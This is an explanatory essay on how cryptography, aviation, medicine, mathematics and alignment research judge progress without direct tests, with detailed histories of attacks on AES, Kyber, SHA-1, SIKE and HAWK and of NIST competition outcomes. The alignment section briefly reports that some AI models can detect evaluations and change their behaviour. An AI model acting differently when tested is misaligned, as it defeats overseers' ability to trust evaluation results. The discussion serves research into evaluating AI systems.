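# How fields judge their progress when success cannot be tested directly

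## Why can some fields not check whether they have succeeded?

Ground truth is a direct and trusted check of whether people have achieved what they aimed at. By 1972, remote-sensing scientists were using the phrase for data collected on the earth's surface to calibrate their measurements, and statisticians and machine-learning researchers later adopted it. Many fields have ground truth, but some don't. No experiment can show that a cipher (a method of scrambling messages so that only the holder of a secret key can read them) will withstand every attack, and test flights can't show that an aircraft's software will fail less than once in a billion hours. Cryptographers, aviation engineers, security engineers and drug developers still have to decide what is good enough to use, and mathematicians and philosophers have to decide which lines of work are making progress. All of them rely on indirect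 evidence, and some have done so for long enough that we can ask how well their judgements held up. AI safety researchers have reason to ask this because they lack ground truth too.

### Two fields that can check

In August 2025 engineers tested the Huajiang Grand Canyon Bridge in Guizhou, China, whose deck is 625 metres above a river, by driving trucks onto it. They used 18 trucks, then 48, then 96, with a total weight of more than 3,300 tons, according to *World's Highest Bridge Huajiang Canyon Bridge Completes Load Testing* (2025) by CREC, a construction group that helped build the bridge. The tests took five days, and the team reported that the bridge's strength, stiffness and dynamic performance met safety standards (RTHK, *World's tallest bridge completes load test in Guizhou*, 2025). The tests do not show what sixty years of corrosion will do, but they come close to establishing, before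 the public drives across, that the new bridge can carry its load.

Weather forecasters are better off still, because they can check their forecasts against the actual weather every day. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes one common measure, based on the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly five kilometres up. Forecasters subtract the normal height, then correlate the forecast pattern with the pattern that occurred. A forecast is considered useful if the correlation is above 60% and very accurate if it is above 80%. On this measure, forecasts for three to ten days ahead improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as good as a five-day forecast in 2005.

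Even in weather forecasting, somebody has to choose what to measure. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has a record going back to 1981 of how many days ahead its forecasts stay above the 80% line. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports no clear recent improvement in that score, although the typical error of the six-day forecast had just fallen to its lowest level yet. Forecasters can disagree about which measure matters more, but they can check both against the actual weather. ECMWF could therefore judge the machine-learning system it began issuing forecasts from in 2025 by its errors, which were 5 to 15% lower than those of the older physics-based system for most variables, according to *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. A field that can check its results this way can adopt a method that works before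 anyone fully understands why it works.

### Five reasons the check may be missing

Some fields make claims about every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. A cipher's designer, for example, claims that nobody can read the messages without the key. A successful attack refutes this claim, but testers can try only the attacks they know, so failing to break the cipher doesn't prove it secure.

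The failure a field is trying to prevent may be too rare to observe. Commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), which takes the target from US Federal Aviation Administration guidance. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years of continuous flight to reach a billion hours.

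Other fields have to wait years for the outcome. Suppose a company develops a pill to prevent dementia in people who start taking it at fifty. The trial that would settle whether it works ends when they are seventy-five, but doctors have to decide what to prescribe long before that.

In pure mathematics, people can check an answer only once it is complete. Other mathematicians, or a computer program, can go through a finished proof line by line, which is about as decisive as a check can be in any field. But a proof with one step missing does not prove the theorem, and someone who has written two hundred pages cannot tell from them whether the missing step would take a week or is impossible.

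Experts may also disagree about what would make an answer right. Philosophers who ask whether people could have free will in a world where physical law fixes every event disagree about both the answer and what should decide it. Some give great weight to ordinary intuitions about particular cases, while others think those intuitions themselves need explaining.

Some of these obstacles are more permanent than others. The dementia trial ends and some proofs get finished, so drug developers and mathematicians can sometimes compare what they believed with what turned out to be true. The cipher's users may learn of a successful attack, but the absence of a known attack never confirms that the cipher is secure.

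### Why experience does not replace the check

Experts might make up for a missing check with judgement. Someone who has studied ciphers for thirty years may well see at a glance that a new design is weak, and psychologists have spent decades studying when such quick judgements can be trusted. Kahneman had built his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong, and Klein on field studies of fire commanders and other professionals whose intuition went right. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they mostly agreed.

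They settled on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough that some cues predict what happens next, and the expert needs long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Their examples include nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could pick out infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it, and when researchers questioned them about particular cases, some of their cues turned out to be missing from the medical literature. By contrast, in a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, political experts' long-range forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under conditions that one can specify.

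The psychologist Robin Hogarth drew a related distinction in 2001, and *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) later refined it. In a kind learning environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful and ties each outcome to the judgement that led to it, while in a wicked one it is poor, misleading or absent. Hogarth's original example of a wicked environment was a New York physician of the early twentieth century who had a reputation for spotting typhoid early. He felt each patient's tongue, predicted typhoid, and was always right, because his unwashed hands spread the disease between patients.

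On the refined account, wickedness is a systematic mismatch between the setting where people learn and the setting where they apply what they have learned. For example, a manager who hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test sees only how those applicants perform, so she cannot learn from experience whether the ones she rejected would have done just as well. More years in the job may not help, because the new data will also exclude rejected applicants. A security engineer has much the same problem with intrusions that nobody noticed.

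Confidence does not help to sort good judgements from bad ones. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he continued to feel certain. Kahneman and Klein attribute confidence largely to how consistent the available information is, so thin and repetitive evidence can make people very confident.

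People can also be skilled at some parts of their job and not others. An auditor who is good with accounts receivable may be poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein cite the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions with real expertise, which includes mathematicians and test pilots. But a mathematician gets prompt feedback on whether an argument holds and very little on whether a famous problem will be solved within ten years. A test pilot learns how an aircraft handles, but not whether its software will fail once in a billion hours. If Kahneman and Klein are right, a mathematician's judgment of an argument deserves much more trust than the same person's forecast about a famous problem.

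All this research concerns individuals, but a field can end up right after most of its members were wrong, because it argues, publishes and repeats experiments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to abandon the idea. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the episode to argue that scientists' judgement has often been poor and that repeated testing has often corrected it. The paper also argues that this correction works well only where hypotheses are easy to test, which is why it has served physics better than psychology. Collective correction is therefore least reliable in fields without ground truth, which cannot count on time alone to remove their mistakes.

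### What the fields use instead

Such fields can look for something observable that would probably be different if they were failing. The main kinds of evidence are below, each with the assumption it depends on.

| Evidence | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attacks | Cryptographers publish a cipher and invite others to defeat it | Able people tried hard and would have announced a success |
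| Margins | Cryptographers measure how far the best known attack falls short of defeating the full cipher | Attacks improve in steps and not in one leap |
| Partial results | Mathematicians prove a weaker theorem of the same kind as the open problem | The weaker theorem lies on the way to the full answer |
| Agreement | Philosophers come to share a view that they used to dispute | They came to it for good reasons and did not just copy one another |
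| Precursors | Airlines record near misses | Near misses share causes with accidents |
| Surrogates | A drug trial measures blood pressure in place of strokes | A drug that improves the measurement also improves the outcome |
| Checks on the judges | Someone plants a known flaw in a system to see whether inspectors find it | Planted flaws resemble real ones |

The evidence in each row of the table does not by itself test the assumption beside it. For example, we cannot tell from ten years without a successful attack whether a hundred specialists tried or nobody did.

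Checks on the judges differ from the other entries because whoever plants the flaw knows the right answer, and so deliberately creates a small piece of ground truth. Hogarth and colleagues recommend something similar for individuals. They let people watch a random process play out many times in simulation, and those people then gave fairly accurate answers to probability problems that most people get wrong. The weakness, as with the hiring manager, is that practice in an artificial setting helps only to the extent that the setting resembles the real one.

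### Judging a product and judging a field

Whether a particular cipher, drug or aircraft is good is a separate question from whether cryptography, drug development or aviation is improving. The trucks at Huajiang tested one bridge, and the result would have been the same even if bridge engineering had been in decline for thirty years. ECMWF's record since 1981 covers forecasting as a whole and can't be used to predict whether it will rain tomorrow.

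A field can make progress by finding out that its products are flawed. When researchers discover a weakness in a cipher that millions of people use, the discovery is bad news about the cipher, but it may well be progress in cryptography because cryptographers have learned something new. The number of discovered flaws can therefore rise because products are getting worse or because the people who examine them are getting better at it.

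Even where nobody can check a field's current products, researchers can in principle test its judgement by measuring how often its earlier verdicts turned out wrong. They collect judgements that experts put on record (this cipher is secure, this approach is promising, this drug prevents strokes) and later count how many of them new evidence has overturned. They must compare that count with the total number of judgements collected, because a famous reversal such as the aether does not show what share of the beliefs physicists held in 1880 has survived.

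A low count of known mistakes may mean that the judges were good, or that nothing could have exposed their mistakes. Philosophical theses are rarely refuted outright, yet few people would conclude that philosophers are more reliable than doctors. The count is most informative where a wrong verdict would probably have been discovered by now, which depends on who has looked for mistakes and how hard they have looked.

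### Alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than any that can be tested today. Four of the five reasons apply to it. The claim that a system is aligned covers every situation it might meet and every user who might try to make it misbehave. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a result by Agarwal that, for AI architectures general enough to run any program, no algorithm can always decide whether such a property holds on every input, though some restricted systems may still be easy to verify. The worst failures may be rare, and Navaie points out that a 99.9% success rate, excellent in most of AI, could hide a catastrophe in the other 0.1%. The decisive outcome comes late, because the systems that worry researchers most do not exist yet, and Bowkis and colleagues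 add that nobody could safely release a dangerous one just to see what it does. Researchers therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and experts can reasonably disagree about what a good result on a proxy implies. The mathematicians' difficulty fits less well, because alignment has no agreed form of finished answer that a checker could go through line by line. Alignment is plausibly a wicked learning environment, because researchers have to apply lessons from weak systems to strong ones. Unlike ciphers, AI systems can also react to the test itself. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that some AI models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

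## What does a record of failed attacks show about a cipher?

Cryptographers can prove that one cipher, the one-time pad, is unbreakable. It combines each message with a random key of the same length that is never reused, and Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that an eavesdropper can learn nothing from the result except the message's length. But people who can safely exchange that much key could usually have exchanged the message instead. Practical ciphers reuse a short key, and nobody has a comparable proof for any of them.

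The designers of these ciphers publish the whole design, so that only the key is secret, and state what an attacker with given resources should be unable to do. Other specialists then try to disprove those claims and publish the best attacks they find, including attacks on deliberately weakened versions. Users decide whether to trust the cipher based largely on that record.

The best-known case is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001 and which now protects much of the world's internet traffic. Daemen and Rijmen proposed the cipher, then called Rijndael, in *The Rijndael Block Cipher*, which gives their reasons for each design choice, analyzes known types of attack, and makes explicit security claims. If they had kept the design secret, a failed attack would have been little evidence that the cipher was secure,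 because the attackers might have failed only because they didn't know how it worked.

### When an attack counts as a break

Cryptographers say a cipher has a security level of n bits if the best known attack takes about 2^n operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion per second would need about ten billion billion years to get through them all. The designer of a cipher with a 128-bit key normally claims that no attack takes less work than trying every key.

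A break is a published attack that takes less work than the designers claimed any attack would need. An attack on this cipher that took 2^110 operations would break it, even though nobody could run the attack. A shortcut of any size shows that the designers misunderstood their own cipher, and the next person to study it may find a much shorter one. If cryptographers counted only practical attacks, they would get their first warning when messages were already readable. Replacing the cipher would then take years, and eavesdroppers could decrypt messages they had stored earlier.

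### AES-128: a margin in rounds

AES-128, the version of AES with a 128-bit key, scrambles each 16-byte block of data by repeating nearly the same step, called a round, ten times. Researchers attack versions with fewer rounds, and the gap between the most rounds they have broken and the full ten is one measure of the cipher's security margin.

| Year | Rounds attacked | Estimated work | Can anyone run it? |
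|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 6 | 2^52 table lookups | Yes |
| 2000 | 7 | 2^120, with nearly every possible block | No |
| 2010 | 7 | 2^116 | No |
| 2011 | 10 (full cipher) | about 2^126 | No |
| 2013 | 7 | 2^99 | No |
| 2023 | 6 | 2^46.4 additions | Yes, in 48 minutes |
| 2026 | 7 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | No |

The practical attacks have stayed at six rounds. *Implementation and Improvement of the Partial Sum Attack on 6-round AES* (Aldà, Aragona and colleagues, 2014) showed that a slightly improved version of the 2000 attack could be run in full. *Partial Sums Meet FFT*, by Dunkelman, Ghosh and colleagues, later combined the attack with a standard method for speeding up large sums. On rented Amazon servers, the old attack took 81 hours and cost $497, while the new one took 48 minutes and cost $5.

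The theoretical attacks on seven rounds of AES show how progress usually comes. The attacker guesses enough key bytes at each end of the cipher to strip off the outer rounds, then compares what is left with a huge precomputed table that describes the four middle rounds. Each guessed byte multiplies the work by up to 256, so researchers try to reduce the number of guesses. In 2010 Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir noticed that one key byte changed only the order of the values they were comparing, so they ignored the order and did not have to guess that byte. Derbez, Fouque and Jean, in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting*, shrank the table and brought the data, time and memory below 2^100 each.

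That record stood for thirteen years. Nasr and Carlini then used an AI model to remove the need to guess one more key byte (*Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*). Their attack uses a fingerprint of the data that is the same whatever the value of that byte. With further optimisations, it is 200 to 800 times faster than the 2013 attack. They argue that the same method cannot remove the guess for any other byte, because all the others pass through a mixing step that destroys the pattern it exploits.

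Measured in rounds, the margin against theoretical attacks has not shrunk since 2000, but the seven-round attack now takes about a billion times less computation. The attacker still needs the victim to encrypt 2^105 specially chosen blocks, a number that *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) does not reduce. The paper calculates that just transmitting these blocks at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years.

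The 2011 attack on all ten rounds has an advantage of about two bits over trying every key, according to Nasr and Carlini. On a strict reading, this breaks the usual claim, but few cryptographers treat it as a break in practice, because the attack still works through essentially all the keys and saves effort only by sharing calculations between similar ones.

### Kyber-512: a margin smaller than the doubt about it

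Kyber lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line, and it is designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST has standardised it as ML-KEM. Its security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Kyber has no rounds to remove, so its security margin is the difference between two estimates of work.

NIST required every candidate to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, and it estimated that trying all AES-128 keys would take 2^143 elementary logic operations, or gates. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, quotes Kyber's designers on Kyber-512, the smallest version. Their preliminary estimate for the best attack was 2^151 gates, 256 times the target. They added that refinements of the analysis and foreseeable improvements in the attack could change this figure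 by a factor of up to 2^16 in either direction. By their account, then, the attack could take as few as 2^135 gates, which is 1/256 of the target, or as many as 2^167.

Researchers have since improved the attacks, and Bernstein cites one simple change that cuts almost ten bits from the gate count. That change alone would reduce 2^151 to about 2^141 and eliminate the whole margin. Kyber's defenders reply that counting gates leaves out the work of fetching data from the enormous memory the attack needs, which would make a real attack considerably harder. They may well be right, and nobody can perform 2^135 operations anyway. But while Dunkelman and colleagues could run and time their attack on six-round AES, nobody can run the attack on Kyber-512, so both sides have to rely on estimates.

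In such cases, Bernstein calls a system broken only if the literature clearly shows that it is easier to break than AES-128. He warns that this rule makes systems look safer than they are, because a system with a doubtful margin counts as safe until someone resolves the doubt.

### SHA-1 failed slowly

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Digital signatures usually cover the fingerprint, not the file. Anyone who can find a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint, can therefore get a signature on a harmless contract and attach it to a harmful one. SHA-1, which NIST published in 1995, produces 160-bit fingerprints. Because any pair of files will do, trial and error finds a SHA-1 collision after about 2^80 attempts.

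In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced an attack on SHA-1 that would take 2^69 evaluations of the function. Nobody ran it, but SHA-1 was now broken in the cryptographers' sense, and the next year NIST told US agencies to stop using it for signatures after 2010. Other researchers refined the attack, and in 2015 a team produced a collision in SHA-1's inner component. In February 2017 researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, which had taken about 2^63 evaluations to produce.

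Users therefore had twelve years' warning, but many took most of that time to act. The main web browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates only around the time the PDFs appeared. Ignoring such warnings altogether can lead to real attacks, as happened with MD5, an older hash function. Hans Dobbertin found a serious weakness in it in 1996, and Wang and her colleagues produced full collisions in 2004. In 2012 investigators discovered that the makers of the Flame spyware had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft certificate.

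### SIKE failed suddenly

SIKE was another key-agreement method meant to withstand quantum computers. David Jao and Luca De Feo published the scheme behind it in 2011, and for eleven years the best attacks on the recommended versions hardly improved. In July 2022 NIST advanced it to the fourth round of its selection process. Bernstein notes that it was broken a few weeks later. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on one processor core.

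SIKE used elliptic curves, which are equations whose solutions, called points, can be added by a fixed rule. It also used maps between curves that preserve this addition. Each user's secret was a long chain of these maps starting from a public curve, and the user published the curve at the end of the chain. Finding the chain from the two curves alone still appears to be very hard. But for two users to get the same key, each also had to publish where the secret chain sent certain known points.

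Castryck and Decru combined those extra points with Ernst Kani's 1997 theorem about surfaces built from pairs of curves. They guessed a small piece of the chain and used the points to construct a map from one such surface to another. If the guess was right, the new surface split back into two curves, which a computer could check quickly. This let them confirm the secret one piece at a time, as with a combination lock that clicks at each correct digit. A longer key added a few more pieces to check instead of multiplying the work.

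An early hint came in 2017, when Christophe Petit showed that the extra points weakened some unusual variants of the scheme, although neither his attack nor later extensions reached the versions proposed for use. The record of the best attacks on SIKE itself was flat, much like the number of rounds reached in AES. Such a record shows that the known techniques have stopped improving, but the attack that broke SIKE used different ones. Researchers had warning about SHA-1 because they kept refining a single line of attack.

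### What a security proof proves

Many schemes come with a theorem, called a reduction, showing that anyone who could break the scheme could also, with some extra work, solve a particular mathematical problem. The proof explains how to turn any successful attack into a method for solving the problem. So if the problem is hard, the scheme is secure in the sense that the theorem defines.

A reduction is useful because attackers can concentrate on one problem instead of many schemes, and because designers have to say exactly which attacks they mean to exclude. It doesn't show that the problem is hard. SIKE had a reduction to a problem that included the extra points, and Castryck and Decru solved that problem.

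The extra work in the recipe also weakens the guarantee. If the problem takes 2^128 operations to solve and the recipe has to run the attacker 2^40 times, the theorem guarantees only that breaking the scheme takes about 2^88 operations. The scheme may be much stronger than that.

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes began circulating a criticism of "provable security" in 2004, and such gaps were central to it. They objected that many proofs guarantee little at the key sizes people use, that some depend on idealised models or contrived problems, and that "provable" is too strong a word. Some proofs were also wrong. OAEP, a widely used way of preparing messages for RSA encryption, was published with a security argument in 1994. Victor Shoup found a gap in the argument in 2001, which others then repaired for RSA. Oded Goldreich replied to Koblitz and Menezes in 2006 that they had misunderstood the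 claims of theoretical cryptography. Defenders generally hold that a wrong or weak proof should be replaced with a better one, and that designers have no substitute for reductions.

Bernstein points out that neither defenders nor critics of security proofs have the evidence to show whether proofs reduce failures. One defence of reductions gives a famous attack on an older encryption standard as an example and says that design errors "usually" take this form, but Bernstein finds only anecdotes to support "usually". He adds that a rule accepting any reduction would accept the theorem that a scheme is as secure as itself. He also cites a critical survey that lists many failures of "provably secure" schemes but does not count the failures of other schemes. Settling the question would require comparing failure rates for schemes with and without proofs.

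Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to attack published constructions and found eight that fail at their stated parameters or do not meet their claims. One was a commitment scheme, which should let users fix a choice in secret and reveal it later without changing it, but a user could reveal any message. All eight failures came from flaws in the constructions and their analysis, which a correct proof is supposed to rule out. The hard problems that the constructions rely on could remain as hard as before.

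Another difficulty is that some reductions are asymptotic. They describe what happens as the problem grows without limit, which may reveal little about the size people use. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) disagrees with a defender of ML-KEM who cited such a reduction in its favour while acknowledging that it was asymptotic.

### What years of survival are worth

Ten years without a successful attack is stronger evidence that a cipher is secure if more teams have tried to break it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new cipher has a serious flaw, and that a competent team would have a 10% chance per year of finding the flaw if it existed. If nobody looks for ten years, the probability of a flaw stays at 50%. If one team looks for those ten years and finds nothing, it falls to about 26%. If ten teams work independently for the same period and find nothing, it falls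 below one in thirty thousand.

In practice nobody knows these numbers. Teams that learned the same techniques from the same textbooks are not independent, so the tenth adds much less than the first, and their chance of finding a flaw like SIKE's may be close to zero until somebody connects it with the right mathematics. The calculation also assumes that a team that finds a flaw publishes it. IBM researchers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, by 1974, but kept quiet at the request of the US National Security Agency. The public record of attacks therefore lacked one of the field's most important methods until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990.

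A model can also be defined so that survival is worthless as evidence. Bernstein describes one in which every cryptosystem is breakable and the chance of having found the attack rises towards 100% with the time spent looking. Any break then confirms the model, and no system's survival can refute it because finding the attack may just take more time. He sees no obvious way to derive testable predictions from it.

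### What AI attackers have found

AI models have recently changed how much effort can go into attacking a cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), models went within a year from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that years of expert review had missed. HAWK, a candidate for NIST's next digital signature standard, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000, supervised by a researcher who did not specialize in lattices. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that earlier researchers had proved would help an attacker, though they did not know whether anyone could find it.

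The attack cut the estimated work for the small HAWK-256 from 2^64 to 2^38. HAWK-512 aimed at 128 bits of security, and *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) puts the new level at 108 bits at most. A separate team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route (*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, 2026). HAWK's designers withdrew it (Wetmore, 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*). The two years of review that HAWK had received were evidently weaker evidence of its security than they had seemed.

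Margins can also shrink suddenly. LEA is a cipher for low-power devices with 24 rounds, and the best published attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 work. Anthropic reports that Mythos found an attack on 13 rounds that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The new attack covers no more rounds than the earlier one, but the earlier one needed too much data and computation for anyone to run.

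AES held up better. Mythos found nothing stronger than the seven-round attack, and Aumasson suggests that this may be the more significant result. How much this failure shows about AES depends on how hard the model tried, and at first it hardly tried. Early runs ended with the model reporting that there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied block cipher. It found the new idea only after a researcher repeatedly told it to stop looking for easy results and to stop changing targets. If the researcher had accepted the early reports, those runs would have been recorded as failed attacks on AES.

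Mythos produced the main idea of the AES attack within days, but Nasr and Carlini spent nearly a month verifying the attack, which nobody can run. They tested the whole method on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. On full-size seven-round AES, they recovered 50 out of 50 keys they had planted, but had to skip two steps that require too much computation. The attacks on HAWK-256 and 13-round LEA were easier to check because the researchers could choose a key and see whether the attack found it.

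In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its unreleased models had found a quantum algorithm against the kind of structured lattice that ML-KEM uses. As one dimension of the problem grows, the computation the algorithm needs rises far more slowly than that of earlier attacks. But ML-KEM keeps that dimension fixed at 256 and gets its higher security levels in another way. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that breaking even ML-KEM-512 this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The older attacks still need much less computation, so the security level has not changed and does not reflect the new result. Even so, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic now has somewhat less long-term confidence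 in the mathematics behind the standard. CIRG expects others to improve the algorithm soon.

Such improvements may never matter in practice. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm simply performs exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer.

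CIRG also reported that Anthropic had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which slower schemes use, and considered this meaningful evidence for their security. It asked AI laboratories to publish what they tried, which systems they could not break, and how much effort they spent on each. A laboratory can count the computing time and money it spent on a failed attack, whereas nobody can reconstruct how many people seriously tried to break SIKE between 2011 and 2022.

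## Do public competitions select ciphers that last?

Cryptographers hold public competitions partly to get many people to attack new designs at once. The organiser publishes a call that sets a required security level, and teams submit full specifications and working software. Anyone may attack the entries, and rival teams have a strong reason to. After about a year, the organiser drops entries that are broken or less attractive, lets the remaining teams make repairs, and opens another round. NIST chose the cipher AES this way, then the hash function SHA-3, and then a set of "post-quantum" schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. *Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2024) records how each contest narrowed.

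| Contest | Entries due | Entries left at each stage | Time to first winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1998 | 15, 5, 1 | 28 months |
| SHA-3 | 2008 | 51, 14, 5, 1 | 48 months |
| Post-quantum | 2017 | 69, 26, 15, 4 | 55 months |

In its final report on the AES contest, NIST said that the winner, Rijndael, had an "adequate" security margin and that its rival Serpent had a "high" one. NIST's only complaints about Serpent were about performance. Four years into the SHA-3 contest, NIST picked Keccak, though it acknowledged that cryptographers had studied three other entries in somewhat more depth. It liked that Keccak worked on different principles from the existing standard. Both winners have held up well, although NIST wrongly accepted that Rijndael's table lookups would not leak keys through their timing.

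A contest can also reduce the attention each design gets from attackers, because it creates designs that would not otherwise exist. A European project complained that the work done on the five AES finalists was very limited compared with the 17 person-years IBM had spent on an earlier standard. According to Regenscheid (2025), *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes*, the post-quantum contest drew 82 submissions from 278 people. NIST accepted 69 of them. Many of the people best qualified to attack these entries were occupied with defending their own.

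### Half of the entries fell

In his 2023 study, Bernstein counted how many of the 69 entries had been broken by 1 November 2023. He judged each entry as submitted in 2017, with its smallest serious parameters, and counted it as broken only if it was clearly easier to break than AES-128. A group's known failure rate is the share of its members that people have publicly shown to fail so far. The true rate is at least as high.

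| Group | Broken | Known failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 33 of 69 | 48% |
| Unbroken after round one | 12 of 48 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for round two | 10 of 28 | 36% |
| Unbroken after round one but passed over | 2 of 20 | 10% |

NIST's list for round two had 26 names, but Bernstein counted merged entries separately and left out two that had changed too much to count as the same scheme.

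Few of the 33 breaks were marginal. In 20 cases, someone had demonstrated the attack or it took almost no computation, and the estimated work exceeded 2^100 in only one case. Attackers could forge signatures for one scheme, WalnutDSA, in under a second. Another, Rainbow, was among the seven finalists when Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could recover a key in an average of 53 hours.

Bernstein compared these results with a hypothetical optimist's prediction that at least 90% of each group would be secure. If each of NIST's 28 choices had an independent 10% chance of failing, ten or more failures would occur about once in 4,000 trials. The failures were not all independent, because four of the ten failed schemes relied on a similar problem and were broken by the same paper. Without those four, the chance of six or more failures among the remaining 24 is about 3%, which is still evidence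 against the optimist's prediction.

### The chance of a late break

The contest's organiser most needs to know how many of the survivors will fail later. In his 2024 survey, Bernstein models this with p(M), the probability that someone publicly breaks a new design within M months. Attackers broke five of the 15 AES entries within a year, so he estimates p(12) at about a third. Suppose an organiser waits 36 months and then picks at random among the unbroken designs. The chance that the winner is breakable is

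(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36)),

where p(∞) is the chance that anyone ever breaks the design. If attackers break 100 of 1,000 designs in the first 36 months and ten more later, the formula gives at least 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1%. Bernstein points out that cryptographers go to great lengths to avoid far smaller risks, such as a user choosing a weak key with probability 2^-64.

The post-quantum data give a much higher figure. Attackers broke 21 of the 69 entries (30%) in round one, which lasted about 13 months, and a total of 33 (48%) within about six years. Using 13 months instead of 36 gives (0.48 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or 25% (second row of the table). An entry that survived 13 months of public attack therefore had at least a one-in-four chance of being breakable. Attackers have also broken ciphers after they won. The organisers of eSTREAM, a European contest for stream ciphers, had to remove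 one of their eight selections five months after announcing them.

### Did NIST choose worse than chance?

The last two rows of the table suggest that people would have been better off using the schemes NIST rejected. Bernstein compares NIST's choices with random selection. He calculates that someone picking 28 of the 48 survivors at random would have had less than a 1% chance of getting at least ten failures among their picks while no more than twelve of the 48 failed.

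That test makes the result look stronger than it is, because the 1% includes the chance that so few of the 48 would fail. If we take the twelve failures as given, a blind choice of 28 would include ten or more of them about 4% of the time. That is still unusual, but the calculation treats each failure as a separate event, which is why Bernstein warns against drawing a firm conclusion. If we leave out the four rank-based schemes, which fell together, attackers broke 6 of NIST's 24 choices (25%) and 8 of the 44 survivors (18%). A blind choice would do at least that badly about one time in five.

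The comparison also depends on how doubtful attacks are counted. Bernstein lists attacks on four schemes built from quadratic equations that may or may not take less computation than breaking AES-128. Under his rule, all four count as unbroken, including one that NIST had chosen and three it had passed over. If all four count as broken, the share broken becomes 11 of 28 (39%) for the schemes NIST chose and 5 of 20 (25%) for those it passed over. Chance would produce such a gap about one time in four, even with the rank-based schemes included. Doubtful attacks on lattice schemes could change the figures for either group.

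So the evidence that NIST chose worse than chance is weak. But there is also no sign in the figures that it chose better than chance, as an organisation that puts security first would hope to do.

### Speed, attention and variety

Bernstein's preferred explanation is that NIST gave more weight to speed than to security and that faster schemes tend to be less secure. Designers can usually make a scheme faster by shortening its keys or cutting its rounds, so a contest for speed may reward the design with the smallest security margin. In his model, if fast designs have a higher rate of late breaks, choosing the fastest survivor raises the chance that the winner will be broken late.

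He has some evidence that speed mattered to NIST. NIST praised the "conservative design choices" of FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, but held it back largely over performance, although a server can do the computation in about a millisecond. It also rejected three unbroken entries as too inefficient. He has not measured whether faster entries failed more often across the 69 entries, so the second half of the explanation remains a guess.

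Bernstein's main alternative explanation is that NIST's choice attracted attackers to the chosen schemes. The rejected schemes may have just as many flaws that nobody has bothered to find. For example, if attackers broke six more of the 20 rejected schemes and no more of the 28 chosen ones, the failure rate of all 48 would rise to 37.5%, slightly above the 35.7% rate for the chosen schemes. However, some rejected schemes closely resembled chosen ones, so an attack on one would probably have worked on the other. Bernstein suggests finding out how cryptanalysts spent their time.

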